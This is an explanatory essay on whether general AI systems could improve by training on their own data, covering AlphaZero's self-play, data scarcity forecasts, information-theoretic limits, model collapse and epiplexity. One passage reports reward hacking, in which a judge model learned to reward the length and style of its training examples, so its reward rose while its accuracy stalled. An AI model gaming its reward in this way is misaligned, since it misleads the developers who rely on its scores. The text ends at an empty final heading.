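# What data a general AI system could train itself on, and why the question is open

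## Where a general system's next training data would come from

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, a method called self-play. It is the best-known success of recursive self-training, in which a system produces data, learns from it, and uses its improved version to produce more. No one knows yet whether a general system, one that writes, programs and answers questions on any subject, could improve in the same way. Much depends on where its data would come from, because self-play is available only in games and a few similar fields.

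Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure. A neural network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of how the game will end. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. Before each move the program simulates 800 continuations, with a preference for moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. The number of times the search chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which has the benefit of looking ahead. The program draws the moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules then fix the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

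l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged the result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games.

In chess, this loop ran for 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final account in *Science* in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. It trained without any human games. The first AlphaGo had learned from databases of games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts,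 and AlphaGo Zero replaced them with self-play.

The rules defined the legal moves, so the program could generate as many valid games as its chips allowed, and they determined the winner of each game without error. This worked at every level of play, because recognising checkmate takes no more skill in a game between superhuman players than in one between beginners.

A general system has no counterpart to this. Nobody can list the legal moves in drafting a contract or planning an experiment, and no rule settles when the contract is finished or whether it is good. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan without access to the rules, but it still learned from games that ended in a definite result.

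### How language models learn

Most general systems today are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over trillions of tokens of text and adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions.

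Training may also use reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers, from another model, or from a verifier, a procedure outside the model that checks whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a verifier. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

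All these methods need a training signal, which consists of an example to learn from and a judgment of that example. For AlphaZero, the example was a game and the judgment was its result. In pretraining, human text supplies both, since a person chose the words and each next word serves as the right answer for the words before it. Human text is hard to replace because a model can write unlimited new text, but nothing in that text shows that it is right.

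### The candidate sources

Self-training, broadly defined, is training a model on data that it produced, selected or scored. The possible sources of this data differ in what supplies the examples and what supplies the scores.

| Source of data | Who supplies the example | Who supplies the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own raw text | The model | Nobody; training treats the text as correct |
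| Human text that the model rewrites | People supply the content, the model the wording | Nobody checks the new wording; its accuracy depends on the human original |
| The model's answers that pass an outside check | The model, usually on problems that people wrote | A verifier, such as a proof checker, a program's tests or an answer key |
| The model's answers that it scores itself | The model, usually on questions that people wrote | The model |
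| Problems that the model sets itself | The model, for both problem and answer | A verifier where one exists, otherwise the model |
| Results of acting in software, with users or in laboratories | The model chooses the action and the surroundings return a result | The program's behaviour, the user's response or the measurement |

Self-training forms an open loop when something independent of the model's current state, such as a test, an experiment or a fixed judge, affects the data or how it is judged. Otherwise, the loop is closed. A model that trains on its own raw text round after round is in a closed loop and risks model collapse, the gradual loss of rare content and then of quality. A model that scores its own answers comes close to a closed loop. Elon Musk described something like this when he compared training on AI-generated data to a model that writes an essay and then grades it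 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

Papers do not always agree on what counts as self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as an iterative process that runs without continuous human supervision. The survey calls this process a closed-loop lifecycle, yet allows teacher models, verifiers and separately trained judges inside it. Requiring automation is reasonable for an engineer who wants to save on human labour, but it leaves open where the improvement came from. A small model that learns from a larger one's answers with no person present would count as self-improving, although all the new ability may come from the larger model.

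### The supply of human text

Two shortages have made these sources a practical concern. One is a shortage of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), published for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, forecasts when language models will use up the public text that people have written. Its estimate of the supply starts from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of text a page and four bytes a token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, these pages hold some 510 trillion tokens. Perhaps 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but training on the same text repeatedly can stretch the supply up to fivefold. After both adjustments, the paper estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

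Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand by combining two projections. The first extends the historical growth of training datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The second is based on computing power. Training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per model parameter, so the dataset should grow with the square root of compute. In the median projection, demand meets supply in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run, would reach that point sooner, in 2027 if the excess is moderate and in 2025 if it is extreme.

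A 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Its authors revised it after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform books and papers as training material, and that models can train on the same text several times with little loss. Each finding increased the estimated supply of usable text severalfold.

October 2026 lies inside the forecast interval, and the public evidence neither confirms exhaustion nor rules it out. Epoch AI's list of dataset sizes runs to August 2025. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 2.4 times as many, 36 trillion, a year later, which matches the growth rate assumed in the forecast. If that pace held, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. At 3.7 times a year, which Epoch gives as the long-run trend for language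 data, it would reach that size around the end of 2026. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is so far from the other entries, including 23 trillion for the same company's gpt-oss-20b, that it is weak evidence of a new trend. These extrapolations are rough because some leading developers do not publish their dataset sizes, and the counts do not separate human text from model-written text.

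In April 2024, Semafor quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that the amount of data on the internet grows by about 7% a year, while the amount used to train AI grows by 200%.

Researchers in 2026 mostly assume that training data is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) defines an available data ratio, the text that exists divided by the text that a given amount of compute could use efficiently, and puts it at around 10% for the next generation of models. This figure comes from two assumptions rather than a new measurement: that public text is nearly used up now, and that the next generation will have 100 times the compute and so need ten times the data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise relies on earlier forecasts that text will run out.

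Other work looks at how to train models when fresh text is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that up to four passes over the same text hardly reduce quality, but that after that extra compute soon brings little improvement. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) discusses rephrasing and distillation as ways to use compute in place of fresh text. How far scarcity will slow AI progress is disputed, and Epoch AI itself, in its report on 2025, judged that the potential bottlenecks to scaling it had examined could probably be overcome.

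### The supply of human verdicts

The other shortage is of human judgement, which more text would not fix. Developers have long relied on people to compare a model's answers and reward the better ones. Yang and colleagues point out that expert feedback is expensive and hard to scale up. A more fundamental problem, they add, is that once a model matches or passes its supervisors in a field, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. A mathematician who cannot tell which of two long proofs is sound can still state a preference, but training on that preference teaches the model what looks convincing to the mathematician.

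Models can already produce enough text to match the volume of human writing used for training. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl, the largest open archive of web pages. They found training on model-written data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where outputs are relatively easy to verify, and thought it unclear whether this success would extend to natural language. They also expected that models would at some point have to learn from interaction with the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

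AlphaZero shows that a system can become more skilled than the judge it learns from. The rules of chess determined the result of each game, and that feedback was enough to train it to play better than any human. A general system likewise does not need a judge more capable than itself, but it lacks one that stays reliable as it improves.

### Better training code and new data

An AI system can also help build its successor without producing any data. It might write a faster training program or find a network design that learns more from each page. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this software progress and defines it as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Forethought argues that progress of this kind can continue despite a shortage of data, in response to people who expect the shortage to halt a rapid cycle of AI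 improving AI.

Choosing training data belongs in the same category as better code, at least when the model only chooses among texts that people wrote. Craw4LLM, a system by Yang and colleagues, scores web pages for their likely value in pretraining before it downloads them. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages. The resulting model is better for the number of pages visited, but everything it learned was already on the web.

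Better code and new data could feed the same cycle, and in practice they are hard to tell apart. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and say that nobody knows what fraction of the gain comes from using data more efficiently. An AI system might also write a program that makes data, such as a simulator with a scoring rule, which would be both better code and a source of new data. The useful test is whether the model receives verdicts that its existing data did not contain. Forethought accepts that software progress alone cannot be enough. Current methods for improving data quality draw on human material, through expert demonstrations, edited web text and copies of software that people built. Above human level, Forethought writes, that "reservoir is empty", and AI would have to make better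 data than any that exists.

### What a positive answer would have to show

To show that a general system can do what AlphaZero did, an experiment would first need to produce gains that continue over many rounds. A single round can raise a model's score by making it more reliably give answers it could already find occasionally, but such gains run out. AlphaZero started from random play, and its updated network always generated the next games. In chess, it passed Stockfish after about 300,000 training steps.

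The gains would also have to appear across many domains, including some where no verifier exists. AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for this than its single name suggests, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of its three games. The copies shared an algorithm, but none used skill learned in another game.

Finally, the experimenters would have to account for every input from people or stronger models. These inputs can include the problems in the training set, the answer key, a judge that another developer trained, or a researcher's decision to stop at the best round. They don't make a method less useful, but they change what the result is evidence for. Silver and colleagues listed the five kinds of game knowledge they had built into AlphaZero: the grid structure of the board, the rules for simulating and scoring play, the use of the rules to encode positions and moves,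 the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of a game. The list for an experiment that starts with a pretrained language model could not be this short, because the model has already learned from trillions of words that people wrote.

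## Proofs about a model that learns only from itself

Accounting for outside inputs matters because a theorem limits what a model can gain without them. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that processing data cannot add information about its source. Several researchers use it to argue that a closed loop cannot improve a model. The proof is only a few lines long and shows what that argument assumes.

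### The inequality

Let X be the truth that a model should learn, for instance which answers to a set of questions are correct. Before any evidence arrives X could take many values, and its entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

For n equally likely values this comes to log₂ n, so the suit of a random playing card has an entropy of 2 bits. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns a second quantity Y. The mutual information of X and Y is the difference:

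I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A card's colour leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the suit.

The proof also needs the chain rule. If someone learns Y and then Z, the total drop in uncertainty is the drop from Y plus the further drop from Z:

H(X) − H(X|Y,Z) = [H(X) − H(X|Y)] + [H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z)]

In the notation of mutual information, this reads

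I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is the information Z adds for someone who already has Y. It is never negative, because extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average.

Now let D be the training data and Z the trained model, and suppose that training uses nothing except D and random numbers unrelated to X. For someone who has the data, the model then adds nothing about X, so I(X;Z|D) = 0. The chain rule can split the joint information in either order:

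I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The two right-hand sides are therefore equal, so I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z). The subtracted term is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D). For example, someone who has seen only the colour of a card can't narrow down its suit any further by writing about it, however much they write.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, apply this to self-training. In round t the model's state Zₜ generates data, and training on that data alone produces Zₜ₊₁. Everything that the new state holds about X has passed through the old one, so

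I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ)

This defines the closed loop exactly. Mutual information is an average over all possible truths, so a particular model may still drift towards a right answer by luck, but no closed procedure can rely on this happening.

### Adding an outside signal

Suppose that a signal S from outside, such as a verifier's verdicts, also affects training. The new state now depends on Zₜ and S together. The same inequality, followed by the chain rule, gives

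I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ,S) = I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ)

The extra term is the information about X that the signal contains beyond what the model already has. Li and colleagues call a pipeline open when its signal adds such information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for context added to a model's input. The context raises the ceiling on reliability only if it contains information about the correct output that the input lacks, so context computed from the input alone does not raise it.

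Random sampling lets a model write a thousand different attempted proofs of a theorem instead of the same one a thousand times, but the random numbers carry no information about which attempts are valid. That information has to come from outside the model. If a proof checker accepts three of the thousand, the new information is which three it accepted. Sampling is still necessary because it provides different attempts to select from.

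A judge can also supply the signal, as long as it does not simply follow the model. If developers retrain the judge each round on the model's outputs, its verdicts derive from Zₜ and the extra term falls to zero. Li and colleagues describe a case from their unfinished work, in which they trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and then decide whether a reply met those requirements. Each new version of the judge learned from the previous version's outputs, with no outside standard. Each version accepted fewer of the same replies, until the judge rejected nearly all of them, though its individual criticisms still looked plausible.

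Li and colleagues give no figures for this case, and their interpretation goes further than the theorem supports. The inequality rules out a systematic gain in information, but it does not imply that a judge will become stricter. A judge that drifted towards accepting everything would be equally consistent with it.

An inconsistent judge can still be useful. In another test, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 prompts and responses 16 times each against a list of requirements. Only 24% received identical verdicts on every requirement all 16 times. Reinforcement learning with this judge still produced a model that, they report, did well on unfamiliar tasks. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out over many updates, whereas a consistent bias accumulates.

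Li and colleagues emphasise that the judge must stay stable, but stability is not enough. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Z₀, then everything that the judge and the later models hold about X comes from Z₀, so their joint information about X can never exceed I(X;Z₀). Such a judge might restore something that later rounds lost, but a fixed judge can take the model past its starting point only if it brings information that the starting model lacked.

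### How much one check can teach

The size of the extra term depends on the difficulty of the problem. Take a question with 1,024 equally likely answers, one of them correct, and a checker that returns yes or no for a single guess. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A yes removes all of it but happens once in 1,024 tries. A no eliminates one candidate and removes about 0.0014 bits. On average the check yields

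(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

With two equally likely answers, yes and no both settle the question, and the check yields 1 bit, about 90 times as much.

If the guess is right with probability p, the yield is the binary entropy of p:

h(p) = p log₂ (1/p) + (1 − p) log₂ (1/(1 − p))

The information in a checker's pass/fail verdict peaks at 1 bit when the model's success rate is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. A checker therefore provides the most information per attempt on problems that the model solves about half the time.

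Reinforcement learning has the same property. It weights each answer by its reward minus a baseline, often the average reward for that problem. When every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average and all the weights are zero. As a model improves, it therefore learns little from any fixed set of problems, and an open loop needs a supply of harder ones. Li and colleagues add that checking the same answer again yields nothing, so a new problem is worth more than a repeated one.

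A worked solution to the question with 1,024 candidates would provide all 10 bits at once, nearly 900 times the average yield of a check. Li and colleagues argue that checks teach more efficiently than reference answers, but they are considering questions with many acceptable answers. If 1,024 answers are equally good, 10 bits of the information in a reference answer only identify which one was chosen, which does not matter. A verdict of acceptable or unacceptable contains none of that irrelevant information. Reference answers are therefore most valuable while the model rarely finds any acceptable answer, and checks become more valuable once it often does.

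A model can also learn the wrong thing from a signal that carries the right information. Li and colleagues trained a judge of mathematics, code and logic on correct solutions from the Gemini family of models and incorrect ones from the MiMo family. Gemini's solutions were longer and had a distinctive style. The judge learned to recognise length and style, so its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the two sources.

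### Why copying loses variety

The data processing inequality allows a closed loop to preserve all of its information indefinitely. To prove that the model gets worse, researchers need another mechanism, usually finite sampling. An answer with a probability of one in a million will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand. If the next model then gives it zero probability, no later round of copying can bring it back.

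In the simplest case, each model reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N items from its predecessor. The chance that two random outputs differ is then multiplied on average by exactly 1 − 1/N each round. With samples of 1,000 items, that chance halves in about 700 rounds.

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, a preprint by an independent researcher, builds a more general theory on this idea. Each round takes m samples from the current distribution, and P̂ₜ stands for the frequencies in that sample. Training then fits the next model to the mixture

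(1 − λ) P̂ₜ + λR

R is the reservoir, a high-entropy distribution, and λ is its share. The reservoir can be real data, a teacher model, human feedback or web search results.

Chen proves that without a reservoir, expected entropy contracts towards a ceiling of log m plus an allowance for imperfect fitting, where m is the number of samples. With a million samples the ceiling is about 20 bits, so the theorem predicts a loss of variety but not that the model will repeat a single answer. Chen also proves that with a reservoir, entropy never falls below λ times the reservoir's entropy, minus a similar allowance.

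Both results assume that the fitting error stays bounded in every round. They also assume that the gradient of the function defining entropy changes at a limited rate, and Chen sets the limit to 1. This second assumption is doubtful for ordinary entropy, because the gradient contains log p, whose slope grows without bound as p approaches zero, which is where rare content disappears. The ceiling is also loose, because the long-run allowance for fitting error is multiplied by roughly m. It is still certain that the entropy of m samples cannot exceed log m, since they contain at most m different items. A language model can have more entropy than its sample, because it also assigns probability to texts outside the sample.

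Entropy is also a poor measure of knowledge. A uniform distribution qualifies as a reservoir under Chen's definition, so a stream of random symbols would maintain variety while adding no information about X. Chen tested distilgpt2, a small language model, by training it repeatedly on its own randomly sampled text. Some diversity survived, but the model became much worse at predicting real text.

### The case for symbolic models

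Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, draws a broader conclusion, that self-improving AI is not near without what he calls symbolic model synthesis. His starting point is an idealised loop in which each new model exactly fits a mixture of fresh data from the true distribution P and text from the previous model Qₜ:

Qₜ₊₁ = αP + (1 − α)Qₜ

Each round multiplies the gap between model and truth by 1 − α, where α is the fraction of fresh data. If 10% of the data is fresh, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. If none is fresh, Qₜ₊₁ equals Qₜ and the model never changes.

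An earlier version of the paper claimed that collapse was inevitable as the share of fresh data approached zero, and that a search over computer programs could escape the data processing inequality. The current version instead treats collapse as one possible outcome and accepts that searching for programs creates no information.

Zenil now argues that a self-improving system must build explicit models of what produced its data and test their predictions against independent evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 can propose the rule "even numbers", which implies that 10 comes next. Infinitely many other rules fit the same four numbers, so the rule still needs testing. The method assumes that the language used to write the models can express the true mechanism concisely, that the search can find it, and that the available evidence can distinguish it from other explanations.

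In a small experiment, Zenil compared three loops for recovering 48 hidden rules that generate binary sequences. Each loop began with eight observed bits and ran for 14 rounds, adding one bit per round.

| How the loop obtained each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| From its own current best program | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| From the true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
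| From the true sequence, where the leading programs were most uncertain | 100% | 100% |

All three loops stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency could not show which loops were improving. The closed loop made almost no progress even though it also selected among explicit programs, so the large difference came from the outside bits. Explicit programs did help in choosing which bit to request. The third loop found the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for random requests.

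Zenil also asked whether language models already favour simple explanations, as a search over programs does. He treated 26 of them as predictors of digit sequences and compared them with a basic statistical code that ignores complexity. A reference predictor that weights programs by their simplicity can never trail this code by more than 3.32 bits. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the language models trailed the code by 4.5 to 128 bits. Zenil limits the finding to these sequences and this way of presenting them. The finding does not show that a language model needs a symbolic component to improve, and none of the models was training on its own output.

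His thesis is less restrictive than its name suggests. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) would satisfy the thesis if it learned to build such models internally and test them with outside tools. Much of the rest of the thesis is that improvement needs independent tests, which is close to the requirement for an open loop.

### Which real loops are closed

Applying any of these results requires deciding what counts as outside information, and a method's name is little help. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a model to revise its solutions in response to criticism from a second, frozen model. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, so the loop is open. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) analyses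 self-improvement as the result of a gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify answers. In its extension to external data, some of the data may come from a better language model, and any gains from that data would be distillation. Even a researcher who discards obviously bad outputs by hand adds outside information.

An open loop has room to improve, but the bound is only an upper limit. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), for instance, reports gains in every round with a verifier but no acceleration across four repeated training runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot predict how many examples a method needs and leaves open how a verifier's errors spread over many rounds.

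### From information to skill

Losing information does not necessarily make a model perform worse, though Li and colleagues write that a closed loop's performance degrades because, in practice, it loses information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If it trains on whichever answer it gives most often, it can end up right every time, with no outside signal or new information. This process, called sharpening, makes likely answers more likely. It harms the model on questions where its most common answer is wrong, so the overall effect depends on how often its most common answers are right.

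Chess shows how much information and skill can differ. The rules determine the best move in every position, so a program that contains the rules has, in Shannon's sense, complete information about perfect play. AlphaZero contained the rules before its first game but played almost at random. Self-play then made it stronger than Stockfish, though it could add no information about best play beyond what the rules already implied.

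Li and colleagues can still count the game results as an outside signal, because the neural network alone did not contain the rules. The loop is closed only if the system is defined as the whole program rather than just the network. Proof checkers raise the same difficulty. A checker's verdict follows entirely from its code, the theorem and the proof, so a model that had memorised the code would formally gain nothing from the verdict. In practice the verdict is useful because the model cannot reliably work it out itself.

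The data processing inequality is a real barrier when no amount of computation on the existing data could answer a question, such as what an experiment that nobody has run would show. In other cases, a system may have all the information it needs but lack the computation to use it. Mutual information ignores the computation required, whereas epiplexity, a newer measure, counts only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

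## What computation alone can add

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues introduced epiplexity in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), partly to explain where the knowledge in AlphaZero's network came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human, although it was trained on no human games. Running a short program for a long time evidently produced something of value, yet the amount of information produced is near zero by the two standard measures.

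### Two measures that ignore computing time

A deterministic computation cannot increase Shannon entropy, the measure behind the data processing inequality, because the input fixes the output. The rules of chess involve no chance, so everything that follows from them has zero entropy.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The first million digits of π look patternless but have low complexity, because a short program computes them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

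K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant, because one way to produce the result is to print x and run f on it. AlphaZero's weights are a result of this kind. In principle, anyone with the rules, the training program and the seed of its random number generator could rerun the training and recover every parameter. The weights are therefore no more complex than those short inputs.

Neither measure counts the time a program takes, which makes sense for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer wouldn't need AlphaZero's network, because it could run minimax, a short program that follows every line of play to its end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax plays perfectly, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so the network is valuable to anyone who doesn't have time to run minimax.

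### Structure and apparent randomness

Epiplexity builds the time limit into the definition. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to datasets and draw samples from them within T, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. If P* is the best program, the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy of X are

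S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A million repetitions of "01" score low on both. A million coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program only has to give every sequence the same probability. A long program is better than a short one only if its predictions save more bits than its extra length adds.

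A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can create apparent randomness. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it, and an observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient observers the time-bounded entropy of such output is nearly its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

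Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can also create structure. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that stay still, oscillators that repeat, and gliders that travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times, so the best program for that observer is short. An observer who can run only a fraction of those steps does better with a catalogue of the objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions. The catalogue makes the program longer, so the same data has higher epiplexity for the weaker observer.

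Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero with an analogy in which minimax corresponds to applying the rules step by step and the network corresponds to the catalogue. The analogy is inexact because epiplexity describes a fixed source of data, whereas AlphaZero's games changed as it improved.

The mathematics also supports less than the examples suggest. The theorem about generators concerns randomness, which a learner cannot use. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that some sources of data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they acknowledge is very modest compared with the growth they estimate for natural data. They think it likely, but do not prove, that predicting the output of a short program can require a predictor arbitrarily longer than the program. Most of the evidence that computation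 creates learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. A network's loss on a token is log 1/P, the number of bits needed to specify that token given the network's prediction. Let Pᵢ be the network just before it trains on token Zᵢ, and P_M the network after all M tokens. The simpler of two estimates is

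S ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

On a graph of loss during training, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. If the losses on three tokens are 5, 3 and 2 bits, and the final network's loss would be 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits. Random data gives an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data gives a small one because the loss falls at once. A large estimate requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time.

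This estimate is a heuristic, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not give a bound. The more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions, which gives the length of an explicit code for the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The area method usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly, so the estimates are more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute amounts.

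### Experiments on data made by computation

The clearest experiment uses cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each consists of a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the transformers soon predicted the result perfectly, so the data contained little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the data had maximal entropy but no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so using computation to generate data does not by itself make the data worth learning from.

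In another test, a program applied rule 30 four times to 32 random cells, and a network had to predict the result with up to five of the starting cells hidden. To predict well, the network had to infer the hidden cells, which the program never does. The network reached the best possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity also rose as the researchers hid more cells. The researchers compare this to a remark by Ilya Sutskever about detective stories: a model that can predict the culprit's name must have worked out the crime from the clues, while the author may have chosen the culprit first and planted the clues afterwards. Training on human text could likewise teach a model a skill that the writers did not use.

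More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a network learns from data. For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the state after 64 steps directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate states. At low compute budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Past a threshold, the step-by-step networks did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. The researchers expect extra computation to keep revealing structure in natural data, since simulating the processes behind that data would take far too much compute.

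### Whether more structure means more useful training

Learning more structure is worthwhile only if it helps with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks on games from the chess site Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information in Shannon's sense, but it is easy to work out the board from the moves and hard to recover the moves from the board. At larger compute budgets, the board-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the two types of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the board-first version was significantly better at judging which side had the better position.

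The researchers attribute this advantage to a richer understanding of the board, but the format could also explain it. In the evaluation task, a network receives a board and produces a continuation, as the board-first network had practised doing, whereas the puzzles consist of sequences of moves.

They also compared kinds of data, training networks of up to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens. Web text had the most epiplexity, chess came second, and a set of small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. This ordering fits the observation that training on text transfers more broadly than training on images, but three datasets are too few to establish a general relationship.

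Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the relationship more directly by training a separate network on each of five large parts of the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven other tasks at r = 0.88, which the researchers call suggestive because they had only five data points. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose the mixture of training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% without selection. With a model of 124 million parameters, the two methods were practically tied, at 39.5% and 39.4%. These gains are small and come from choosing among texts that people had written.

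Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. A network that has learned the collisions of rule 54 in great detail may have learned nothing that helps it draft a contract, so someone still has to decide what is worth learning.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the measure to models that set and solve their own problems. Everything such a model writes derives from the same weights, so it adds no Shannon information. It can still be useful, because a problem may be much easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can quickly multiply two prime numbers to produce a factoring problem and its answer. The solver learns nothing new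 if the primes are small, and the answers look like noise if they are very large. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a loop will stall unless each round offers more learnable structure than the last.

They add that a loop with no data or a fixed dataset has a limit and will eventually need outside information. That limit is real, but the argument doesn't show how soon a loop would reach it. The rules of chess are also fixed and finite, and AlphaZero surpassed every human player without exhausting what could be learned from them.

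### Schaul's three conditions

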